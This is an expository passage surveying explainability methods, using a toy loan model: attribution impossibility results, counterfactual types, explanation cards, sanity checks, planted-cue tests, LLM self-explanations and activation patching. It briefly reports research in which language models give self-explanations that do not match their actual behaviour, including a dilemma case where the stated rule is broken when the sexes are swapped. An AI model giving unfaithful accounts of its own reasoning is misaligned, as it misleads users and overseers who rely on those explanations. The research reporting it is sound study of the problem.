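Suppose the applicant earns £40,000 and the baseline is a person with no income. One lender gives no points for the first £32,000 of income and one point for each £1,000 above that, so she gets 8 points. Another gives no points for the first £22,000, adds one point for each £1,000 from £22,000 to £35,000, and subtracts one for each £1,000 above that, so she gets 13 − 5 = 8 points. Integrated gradients and SHAP both give income a score of +8 for both lenders, but earning another £1,000 would gain her a point with the first lender and lose her a point with the second.

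A score of zero is no safer to interpret, since the model's output can return to its baseline value as a feature changes and still be changing steeply at that point. Shapley values near zero therefore don't show in general that a feature has no effect, though Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials that drew this conclusion about certain eligibility criteria and patients' survival.

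The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they give the right answer for very small changes. It does not apply to linear models either, since dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight. The theorem is a worst-case result, so a rule fails if it goes wrong for a single model in the class. Lenders may use models that produce fewer failures, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets. They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, if the applicant wants to know what another thousand pounds of income would do, someone can run the model with an income of 41.

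### Recourse and robustness

A counterfactual search does query the model about changes, but making its explanations robust can conflict with providing recourse. People generally want explanations to be *robust*, so that a small change in the input doesn't produce a very different explanation. Someone who wants recourse also needs the explanation to point towards a change that would help her. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) calls this second property recourse sensitivity, and uses a utility function to specify which changes in the decision matter to the user. The paper proves that no single attribution method can, in general, have both properties. The result covers counterfactuals because a recommended change is also a list with one number per feature. The counterexamples include LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients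 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

A model with one feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a lender offers subsidised loans to people who earn up to 30 and ordinary loans to people who earn at least 50, and nobody can change their income by more than 12. The explanation is a number that is negative if the person should earn less and positive if they should earn more. It must be negative for someone who earns 31, who can reach only the subsidised loan, and positive for someone who earns 49, who can reach only the ordinary one. If it changes gradually with income, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though the person could reach at least one of the loans. To avoid this, the explanation has to change abruptly from negative to positive, so two people who earn 39.9 and 40.1 may get opposite recommendations that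 are both correct.

Many models don't have this problem. In the toy model, the lender can always tell an applicant what income she needs at her present debt, and similar applicants get similar figures. Fokkema and colleagues identify classes of continuous functions for which recourse sensitivity can be achieved. They also suggest returning a set of explanations, so that the person who earns 40 would learn about both loans. When the acceptable region has separate parts, this is a good reason to prefer methods that return several counterfactuals, such as DiCE.

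Another kind of instability appears when a lender retrains its model. If two features carry much the same information, as salary and bank balance often do, training can produce equally accurate models that differ in which feature they rely on more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. If one model relies more on salary and another more on the balance, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it can be stable only if it leaves the pair unordered. An auditor who sees salary ranked first one year and the balance ranked first the next therefore can't conclude that the lender has changed its policy.

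### How much an explanation rules out

An explanation can be true and still leave almost everything about a model open. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, measure how much it rules out. They take the measure from *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, a 2025 paper largely by the same researchers. It relies on the Rademacher complexity of a class of models F:

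Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

To measure the complexity of a set of models F, we draw n people at random, give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the model g in F whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is high if F contains a good match for almost any labels. An explanation is *informative* if the set of models that fit both the prediction and the explanation has a lower complexity than the set that fit the prediction alone.

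Without further guarantees, a counterfactual is uninformative when F contains every continuous function with values between 0 and 1. Almost certainly, none of the finitely many people in the sample has exactly the values of the counterfactual x_C. We can therefore take any model g that fits the prediction and change it only near x_C, so that it approves that point but its output stays the same for everyone in the sample. The changed model fits the explanation and matches the labels as well as g did, so the complexity has not fallen. Adding that approval continues if one feature keeps rising doesn't help, because with two or more features those extra points form a line, which a random sample almost certainly misses.

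A guarantee for a whole box around x_C does lower the complexity. With n = 1 and no guarantee, a model can output 1 if the label is +1 and 0 if it is −1, so the complexity is 0.5. If the lender approves scores of at least 0.5 and guarantees approval in a box that contains a tenth of the population, the best match for a person in the box with the label −1 is −0.5 instead of 0. The complexity then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.475. A smaller box gives a smaller reduction.

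SHAP values are also uninformative without such a guarantee. They add up to the output minus a constant, so if each SHAP value stays within a margin εⱼ throughout a region, the output can vary there by no more than the sum of the margins. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with this guarantee are informative, provided the region has positive probability and the margins are small enough.

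These theorems assume that readers know little about the model except that it is continuous. An applicant who can reach x_C exactly, with everything else unchanged, can still rely on the counterfactual. She can also infer far more if she knows that the model is simple. Suppose the lender promises that the score never falls when income rises or debt falls. From "you would have got the loan with an income of 45 and a debt of 15", she can work out that anyone who earns at least 45 and owes at most 15 would get it too. The proof also depends on continuous features. If an application form has only a few yes-or-no questions, a random person might well match the counterfactual exactly.

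### Five kinds of counterfactual

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) classifies counterfactuals by what they guarantee, assuming finitely many features and values. A *necessary* reason is a part of the case without which the decision would have been different. A *sufficient* reason is a set of values whose presence would have changed the decision.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
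|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

They state nine axioms and prove that particular axioms pick out five types of counterfactual. In the next table, E stands for the values the explanation mentions.

| Type | Guarantee | Axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No case without E gets this outcome | Coreness, non-triviality | Hot weather, for the beach |
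| Local necessary | Changing exactly the values in E, to anything else, changes this outcome | Feasibility, sceptical validity | Mild weather, for a climber who goes to the mountain |
| Global sufficient | No case with E gets this outcome | Strong validity | Hot weather, against the mountain |
| Sceptical sufficient (local) | No case with E gets this outcome, and all of E is new to this case | Novelty, strong validity | Hot weather, against the cinema for a reader on a freezing day |
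| Credulous sufficient (local) | Putting E into this case changes its outcome, and all of E is new to it | Novelty, weak validity | Skiing, against the cinema for the same reader |

Skiing is only a credulous reason because a skier on a mild day also goes to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all published methods give credulous reasons, including those of Wachter and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and DiCE. In the toy model, an income of 45 would get the applicant her loan, but someone who earns 45 and owes 20 scores −10.

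Amgoud and Cooper list seven sets of axioms and show that no method can satisfy every axiom in any one set. One set consists of *success* (every case gets at least one explanation), novelty (an explanation lists only changes) and strong validity (an explanation guarantees the outcome for anyone it fits). Suppose a lender approves only people who have no debts and want a medium-term loan, and an applicant with debts asks for a medium-term loan. An explanation that guarantees approval for anyone it fits must mention both "no debts" and "medium term", but "medium term" isn't a change for her. A lender that must always give an explanation, and may list only changes, can therefore offer only the weaker guarantee.

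Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people best because they are short and cover many changes at once. They cite research on what people prefer but did not test these explanations on anyone. With numerical features, there may also be no local necessary reason to give, and the applicant has none. Her income of 40 would be a local necessary reason for the refusal only if every other income would have got her the loan, but an income of 39 would not have. Her debt fails the same test, as does the combination of the two.

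### How hard counterfactuals are to find

The time needed to find the nearest counterfactual depends on the model. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For linear classifiers, decision trees and monotonic models, the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks with max(0, ·) units and for ensembles of models, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the search NP-hard even for a linear classifier, if a neural network is used to measure plausibility.

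Artelt and colleagues prove that even finding a nearly best counterfactual can be hard. They study the objective of Wachter and colleagues for models with yes-or-no inputs. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. With p(n) = n and n = 20, this factor exceeds a million. The result holds for networks with a single hidden layer, for averaged decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models. The proofs convert 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, into a search for a counterfactual. An algorithm with the guarantee would then solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

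These are worst cases, and Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic searches often find useful counterfactuals. Anyone who can run the model can check with a single query that a counterfactual works, but checking that it is the nearest is much harder because it requires ruling out every closer alternative. An applicant may therefore get advice that works but requires more of her than necessary, without anybody noticing. For continuous features such as income, how hard the general problem is remains largely an open question.

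When a model is monotonic, the search for a counterfactual is fast, and the applicant can safely assume that doing more than the counterfactual recommends won't harm her.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers add the missing guarantees to the explanation itself, in a format called an Explanation Card. Their example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and apply again at 34.

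Her new application will differ from the counterfactual in both age and income, so her plan depends on assumptions the bank has not confirmed. The table lists three she might make. Here f is the model's score, t the approval threshold, x₀ her present record, x_C the counterfactual, and eⱼ a unit increase in feature j.

| Assumption | Condition | What she wrongly infers if it fails |
|---|---|---|
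| Monotonicity | From x_C, and other approved points x in a chosen set, f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0 | $16,000 in the account, or a higher income, must be at least as good |
| Stability of the counterfactual | f(x) ≥ t throughout a box around x_C | The advice will still hold when she is 34 |
| Stability around the input | f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) throughout a box around x₀ | A similar colleague with $4,500 also needs about $10,000 more |

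If either of the first two assumptions fails, she could save for two years and be refused again. Ordinary models can behave this way. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict income from American census data. One counterfactual they show for this model stops working if the person's weekly hours rise further.

With a single decision tree, the bank can find the region in which its advice holds. Each question on the path to a decision sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form a box. Suppose the tree approves people aged up to 40 who earn over $45,000 and have over $12,000 in their account, and refuses people in the same age and income group who have less. The approval box contains both the counterfactual and the applicant's plan, so the bank can assure her on the card that the plan will work. If the age limit were 33, the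 bank would have to warn her that the advice expires before she can complete it.

To find out who else can use the advice, the bank shifts the approval box back by the recommended $10,000 and keeps only the part where it currently refuses people. This leaves balances between $2,000 and $12,000. The colleague with $4,500 can also get the loan by adding $10,000, but someone with $1,500 would have only $11,500 and be refused.

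Günther and colleagues show a card for another applicant, who has no savings, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should save 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount would also work as long as they don't open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. Hardly anyone would guess from the counterfactual alone that opening a checking account could lead to a refusal.

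A second type of card accompanies SHAP values, for a doctor who is checking a model's predictions of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age and a 53-year-old has a value of about zero, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the younger patient were older. Günther and colleagues use another example to show that the opposite can be true. The SHAP values for age rise with age, but the prediction for the patient falls when only his age increases. Changing his age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the SHAP values for age doesn't show those changes.

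The doctor's reading is correct if the model is additive, and roughly correct if it is nearly additive for similar patients. Günther and colleagues give a test for this. Suppose that in some region, for each of the d features, the variance of its SHAP value among cases with the same feature value is at most ε on average. Then some additive model matches f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1.

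The card plots SHAP values for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. It also shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies each neighbour's age. If these are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age. This fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Even for an additive model, a single attribution does not reveal the slope. A plot of many attributions can, but it requires running the model many times.

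Both of the cards' printed examples for counterfactuals use a single decision tree, so a bank with a neural network would need another way to establish the box. The guarantee also covers only the present model, so it may lapse if the bank retrains the model before the applicant is 34. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

### Whether activations determine the concepts

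The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues also apply inside a network if we treat the activations of one layer as the inputs to the later layers. In the first lender's model, the score h₁ − h₂ − 5 is linear in spare income and heavy debt, so attributions to these two concepts show how changing either would affect the score. If several nonlinear layers follow the concepts, a complete and linear attribution can mislead just as it does for income. TCAV avoids this problem because it uses a derivative, but it describes only the effect of small changes.

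When nobody chose the concepts in advance, a prior problem is *identifiability*, which is whether the activations determine a single set of concepts. In the earlier example of non-negative factorisation, the only pair of non-negative directions that reproduces the three patches is (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), apart from rescaled versions, because the first patch contains only the first direction and the last patch only the second.

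Without such pure examples, the answer is no longer unique. Suppose the original directions stand for grass and stripes, and the only patches are (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3). The original directions reproduce both patches exactly, with one unit of each direction for the first patch, and two units of grass plus one of stripes for the second. But the directions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 0), which stand for "grass with stripes" and grass, also reproduce both patches exactly. The first patch is one unit of "grass with stripes", and the second is one unit of each direction. To choose between the two pairs, an analyst needs either patches that show stripes without grass or some further assumption.

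## Tests of explanations on models whose behaviour is known

Explanations are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a trained network has learned. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) point out in *CID* that there is no accepted ground truth for how much each feature matters, and that different methods can rank the features differently for the same model and data. Researchers therefore create cases where they do know the answer. They plant a rule in the training data and confirm that the model follows it, or they scramble a model's weights to destroy what it has learned. Then they check whether the explanations change as they should.

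Suppose the lender's clerks used to stamp every form they approved, and a model trained on those forms learned to add 10 points for a stamp. The applicant who scores −5 would score 5 with a stamp and get the loan. A good explanation of the decision on a stamped application should show that the stamp mattered if this model made the decision, but not if the original model did, since the original ignores stamps.

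These tests don't need human judges, because software can compare the explanation with the known answer. The researchers change the training data, the inputs or whole layers of weights, but don't alter particular internal values to see what each one does.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps of trained networks with maps made after replacing the networks' weights with random numbers. They randomised one more block at a time, from the output layer back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each step. If the map stays the same when all the weights are random, it can't depend on anything the network learned. They tested Inception v3, a large network that recognises objects in photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

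The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through each max(0, ·) unit, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map, did the same. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its class.

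In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the model had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed close to the original. But when the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Multiplying its gradient of +1 and −2 by the applicant's income of 40 and debt of 15 gives +40 and −30. With a random gradient of −0.8 and +1.5, the products are −32 and +22.5. Both signs have flipped, but the income product is still larger in size, mainly because the income is larger than the debt. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero and stays zero after multiplication, so the digit shows up whatever the network has learned.

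Whether a method passes can depend on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed. But by one of their measures, the structural similarity index, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. They also warn against judging maps by eye, because an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

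Later researchers have kept the test but tend to claim less for it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated it and found that the methods that don't modify gradients do respond to random weights. Designers of new methods now often report its results, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for the maps of a new type of image classifier. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other tests, citing published criticisms of randomising a network from the top down.

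According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method must pass to count as an explanation, but passing is not enough. A program that printed the network's weights as coloured dots would pass, because the dots would change with the weights, but it would explain nothing.

A method that gives the same explanation after the weights change is at fault only if the model's outputs have changed too. The two lenders described earlier have different weights but always give the same scores, so integrated gradients must give them the same attributions. Randomising the weights changes both the outputs and the internal states, so passing the randomisation test doesn't show which of the two a map describes.

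### Planting a misleading cue

A harder test is whether an explanation can reveal a specific flaw. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the flaw is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand X-rays labelled by bone maturity, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs.

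To confirm that a model had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class associated with it. For a normal model, images had to switch less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

They then compared each saliency map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity of the two maps, where 1 means identical. As a rule of thumb, they count values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high.

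| Images and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The scores in the first and third rows are less encouraging when compared with those in the rows below them. For dogs, the gradient map resembles the ideal map slightly more when the model ignores the tag than when it relies on it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would learn almost nothing about whether her model relied on it. Guided backpropagation has the highest scores in the rows where the model relies on the tag, even though it failed the randomisation test. It may highlight the tag largely because the tag has sharp edges.

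These results apply to an engineer who already has tagged images to inspect. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images, where a saliency map may have nothing to highlight. Integrated gradients multiply by the input's distance from the baseline. In the loan example, if the baseline is an unstamped form, they therefore give the stamp a score of 0 for every unstamped application, even though a stamp would have got the applicant her loan.

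Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps of normal images don't reveal an unknown tag, although for images of hands, the gradient maps of flawed and normal models did differ, with a weak similarity of 0.37. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from flawed and clean models, and argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But an engineer usually has no clean copy of her model for comparison, and even if she had one, she couldn't tell from a difference between the maps alone that she should look for a hospital tag.

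TCAV did better than the saliency maps in some respects. It detected the tag and the stripes when the analysts supplied examples of them, and it produced fewer false alarms. But it missed the blurred background even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, such as clinical ones, the scores did not distinguish the flawed model from the normal one. An example-based method, which ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction, was similarly limited because the analyst had to choose a test image that contained the cue.

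Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual explanations. In the toy case, a counterfactual search starting from an unstamped form could find the stamp, because adding one changes the decision, but only if the search could change that feature. For an X-ray, the search would have to invent a hospital tag, which would be hard for a method that changes pixels or stays close to familiar images.

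More recent work tries to find the cue without having to guess it first. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for concepts that recur in explanations of which moments of a recording mattered. The researchers planted five cues, and the models learned to rely on four of them. The pipeline clearly named three of the four and described the other, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. These results improve on those from 2022, but four learned cues are too few to estimate how often the pipeline would miss one.

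### Changing the game

People often use saliency maps to support larger claims about what a system is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined such claims about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They found 46 of these claims in 11 papers, and only 3 had further or more direct experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of this kind by changing the game and recomputing the maps. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. One agent's map highlighted the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlighting should have followed the gap when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved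 them right. It also did not follow the gap when they moved the ball and paddle along with the bricks.

In Amidar, the agent travels along passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure, so the agent may have used it as a guide. To test this, Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, often because it died early, but the salience of the score hardly changed. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

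The remaining hypothesis was that enemies became more salient as they approached, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby danger. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, distance and salience had almost no correlation for any of the five enemies (between −0.063 and 0.039).

The maps may still have been right about which pixels mattered. The Breakout agent may have responded to a gap in one position and not in others, in which case only the explanation about aiming was wrong. In Amidar, the score did affect the agent's play, but its salience didn't show how. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by experiment.

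*UNMASK* (2026) applies much the same approach to text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training texts, proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require, and writes a short program to check texts for each one. For example, if the proposed pattern is exclamation marks as a cue for positive reviews, the program could check for an exclamation mark. Another language model later writes counterfactual edits, which help show whether the classifier relies on the pattern or the pattern merely occurs in the data.

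### Counterfactuals as a yardstick

Researchers can also use counterfactual texts to score concept-based explanations. Abraham and colleagues introduced a well-known benchmark for this, CEBaB, in 2022. It contains restaurant reviews and edited versions in which people changed only one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two versions is the effect of that aspect. If the predicted rating falls from 4 stars to 3 when good service becomes bad, and a concept-based method estimates a fall of 0.4, the method's error is 0.6 stars.

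Like the causal concept effect described earlier, this benchmark measures only how the output depends on the input, but it uses human edits instead of generated images. A concept-based method may use activations to make its estimate, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the method describes them correctly.

Language models can now write edited versions too, but some may be implausible. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that they applied a method by Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent patients. They also object that most earlier tests change only one concept at a time and so miss how concepts interact. They therefore take their counterfactuals from real datasets, pairing people who differ in at most two features.

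They use these pairs to test free-text explanations that language models give of their own answers. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for one patient and explains why. Another language model, the predictor, sees that answer and has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

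If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, it removes 5 of the 20 points of error, so the score is 25 per cent. Scores ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent across 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model's explanations therefore helped, but most of the errors remained. About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors in the study.

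In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation was a general rule against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, which broke that rule.

When a predictor is allowed to decline to guess, explanations can raise its overall accuracy by making it guess more often, without making its guesses more reliable. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the predictor was an older model, GPT-3.5, which had this option. In one condition, its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 71 per cent when it saw explanations. But it also guessed in 94 per cent of cases instead of 62, and its accuracy when it did guess was about the same, 77 per cent before and 76 after. Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring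 a prediction for every pair.

Conti and colleagues instead use counterfactuals to produce a saliency score for each feature. They generate some altered inputs that change the decision and some that don't, then compare the two groups one feature at a time. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the area the two distributions share to the total area they cover. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 44 to 54 in the inputs that change the decision and from 36 to 46 in those that don't. The distributions share an area of 0.2 and together cover 1.8, so income scores about 0.89. If debts are spread evenly from 8 to 18 in the first group and from 10 to 20 in the second, debt scores about 0.33.

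On diabetes and heart disease data, this method did better than existing ones on common faithfulness measures, which check how the prediction changes when one removes the highest-scoring features or keeps only those. These measures still require one to choose what replaces a removed feature, much as integrated gradients require a baseline.

### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

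If a language model predicts that a house is worth less than $1.5 million, a user can ask it what change to the house would have raised the prediction above that amount. If its answer is a fourth bedroom, anyone can check this by giving the model the altered description in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models. They used tasks small enough that they could ask each model for a prediction in every possible case. For example, one task was to predict income from 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 combinations. They therefore knew which changes would alter each prediction and which of those was the smallest.

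When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but was far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked, but in the house-price task it overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 42 per cent of the greatest possible distance. When it had to make a house more valuable, it often chose the largest and best-equipped house available. This is like telling the applicant in the toy example that she would have got the loan if she had been a millionaire with no debts. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

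When asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to change too little. In the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Those that worked were much closer to minimal, but across all the tasks only 14.9 per cent were minimal, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for reasons for these failures. The model they checked gave fairly stable predictions, since 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But one of them never tried, in 30 reasoning traces, to predict what it would say about the altered house. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

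Other studies disagree about how often such counterfactuals work. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that models consistently struggle to produce working ones, and that a model's answer about the altered input depends heavily on whether the original prediction and the instructions are still in the conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues recheck every counterfactual in a new conversation so that the earlier answer cannot influence the later one.

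In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then to edit the text so that their own answer would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues included much smaller models and measured only how close an edit stayed to the original text, without knowing the smallest edit that would have worked.

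They also measured how often the models edited words that people had marked as evidence. If a model changes four words and three of them are in marked passages, it scores 0.75. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing raised this score and kept the edits closer to the original, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. So an explanation can seem more sensible to people even as it describes the model less accurately.

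A practical remedy is to run the model on each proposed edit. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives a language model feedback on its attempts, including feature attributions and the confidence of the model being explained, and lets it revise them. This balanced making edits that work with keeping them small better than three existing methods did. Testing each edit this way also turns self-explanation back into an ordinary counterfactual search.

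These findings may be out of date for the most capable systems. The newest models that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and Kalyvas and colleagues used older model families. The tests of GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries covered free-text explanations, which don't have to name a change that would alter the answer.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

The planted-cue test can't distinguish between models that behave identically but use different hidden units, like the twin models described earlier. An explanation that correctly reported the effect of a stamp would pass the test for either model.

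The same limit applies to methods that read activations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues judged from a model's outputs whether it relied on a tag. When TCAV detected the tag, it correctly identified something that affected those outputs, but the test did not establish that the network used the direction TCAV had found. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and they infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. This evidence is also indirect, because the test compares predictions with outputs without examining the computation. Checking a claim about internal states requires a network whose activations have a known structure, or an experiment that changes the activations.

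It is also unclear how well automatic scores predict what people can do with an explanation. A structural similarity of 0.65 measures how alike two images are, but not whether a radiologist would notice the tag or know that it was a problem. Because a method that scores well may still be of little use to the person deciding whether to deploy the model, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a study with 200 participants.

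## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Counterfactual questions can also be about a model's internal states. The concept-level counterfactual described earlier is about what the lender would have decided if the applicant's heavy debt had been at 0 and her spare income had stayed at 5. Someone with access to the model can find out by running it with the unit for heavy debt set to 0.

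### Activation patching step by step

Researchers call this experiment *activation patching*, and it takes four steps.

1. In the clean run, we give the model the actual applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15. Both hidden units are at 5, and her score is −5.
2. In the counterfactual run, we give it someone else and record the internal values. The neighbour who earns 40 and owes 10 has an h₁ of 10, an h₂ of 0 and a score of 5.
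3. We run the model on the applicant again, but replace her h₂ with the neighbour's.
4. We measure the change in the output. The score is now 5 − 0 − 5 = 0, so the lender grants the loan.

The procedure is the same for a language model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the clean input "Paris is the capital of" and the counterfactual input "Rome is the capital of". The experimenter replaces the activations for "Paris" at some layer with those for "Rome" and checks whether the model's answer changes from France to Italy.

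In the twin model, two units each contribute 2.5 to the penalty for heavy debt. Setting one of them to 0 gives 5 − 0 − 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, and the lender still refuses the loan. It grants the loan only if we set both to 0. Patching one unit at a time therefore distinguishes the twins, even though they have the same input-level counterfactuals.

Patching can also show which internal units an input acts through. The applicant and this neighbour differ only in debt, so debt is the only input that can explain their different outcomes. But debt acts through both hidden units. Patching h₁ from 5 to 10 raises the applicant's score by 5, and so does patching h₂ from 5 to 0.

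The result depends on the choice of counterfactual run. The table shows how the applicant's score changes when we copy one value at a time from each of three neighbours, all of whom score 5.

| Neighbour | Neighbour's h₁ and h₂ | Applicant's score with the neighbour's h₁ | Applicant's score with the neighbour's h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40, owes 10 | 10 and 0 | 0 (granted) | 0 (granted) |
| Earns 50, owes 15 | 15 and 5 | 5 (granted) | −5 (refused) |
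| Earns 60, owes 20 | 20 and 10 | 10 (granted) | −10 (refused) |

An engineer who compared the applicant only with the neighbour who had the same debt would see no effect from h₂ and might conclude that it played no part in the refusal. Activation patching therefore needs a foil, just as a counterfactual explanation does.

### Whether a model uses a concept

Suppose the lender's model had a third hidden unit that tracked applicants' ages but had a weight of 0 in the score. A classifier trained on the activations could predict ages, and an auditor might conclude that the lender discriminates by age. Overwriting the unit would show that it affects no decision. Doumanoglou and colleagues make this point about image networks. The direction that detects a concept shows where in a picture the concept is, but not whether the rest of the network responds to it.

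Researchers use three main kinds of experiment to change a model's internal states. *Ablation* removes a concept from the activations, for example by setting a unit to zero. *Steering* adds more of the concept by moving the activations along its direction. *Patching* replaces the concept's value with one from another run.

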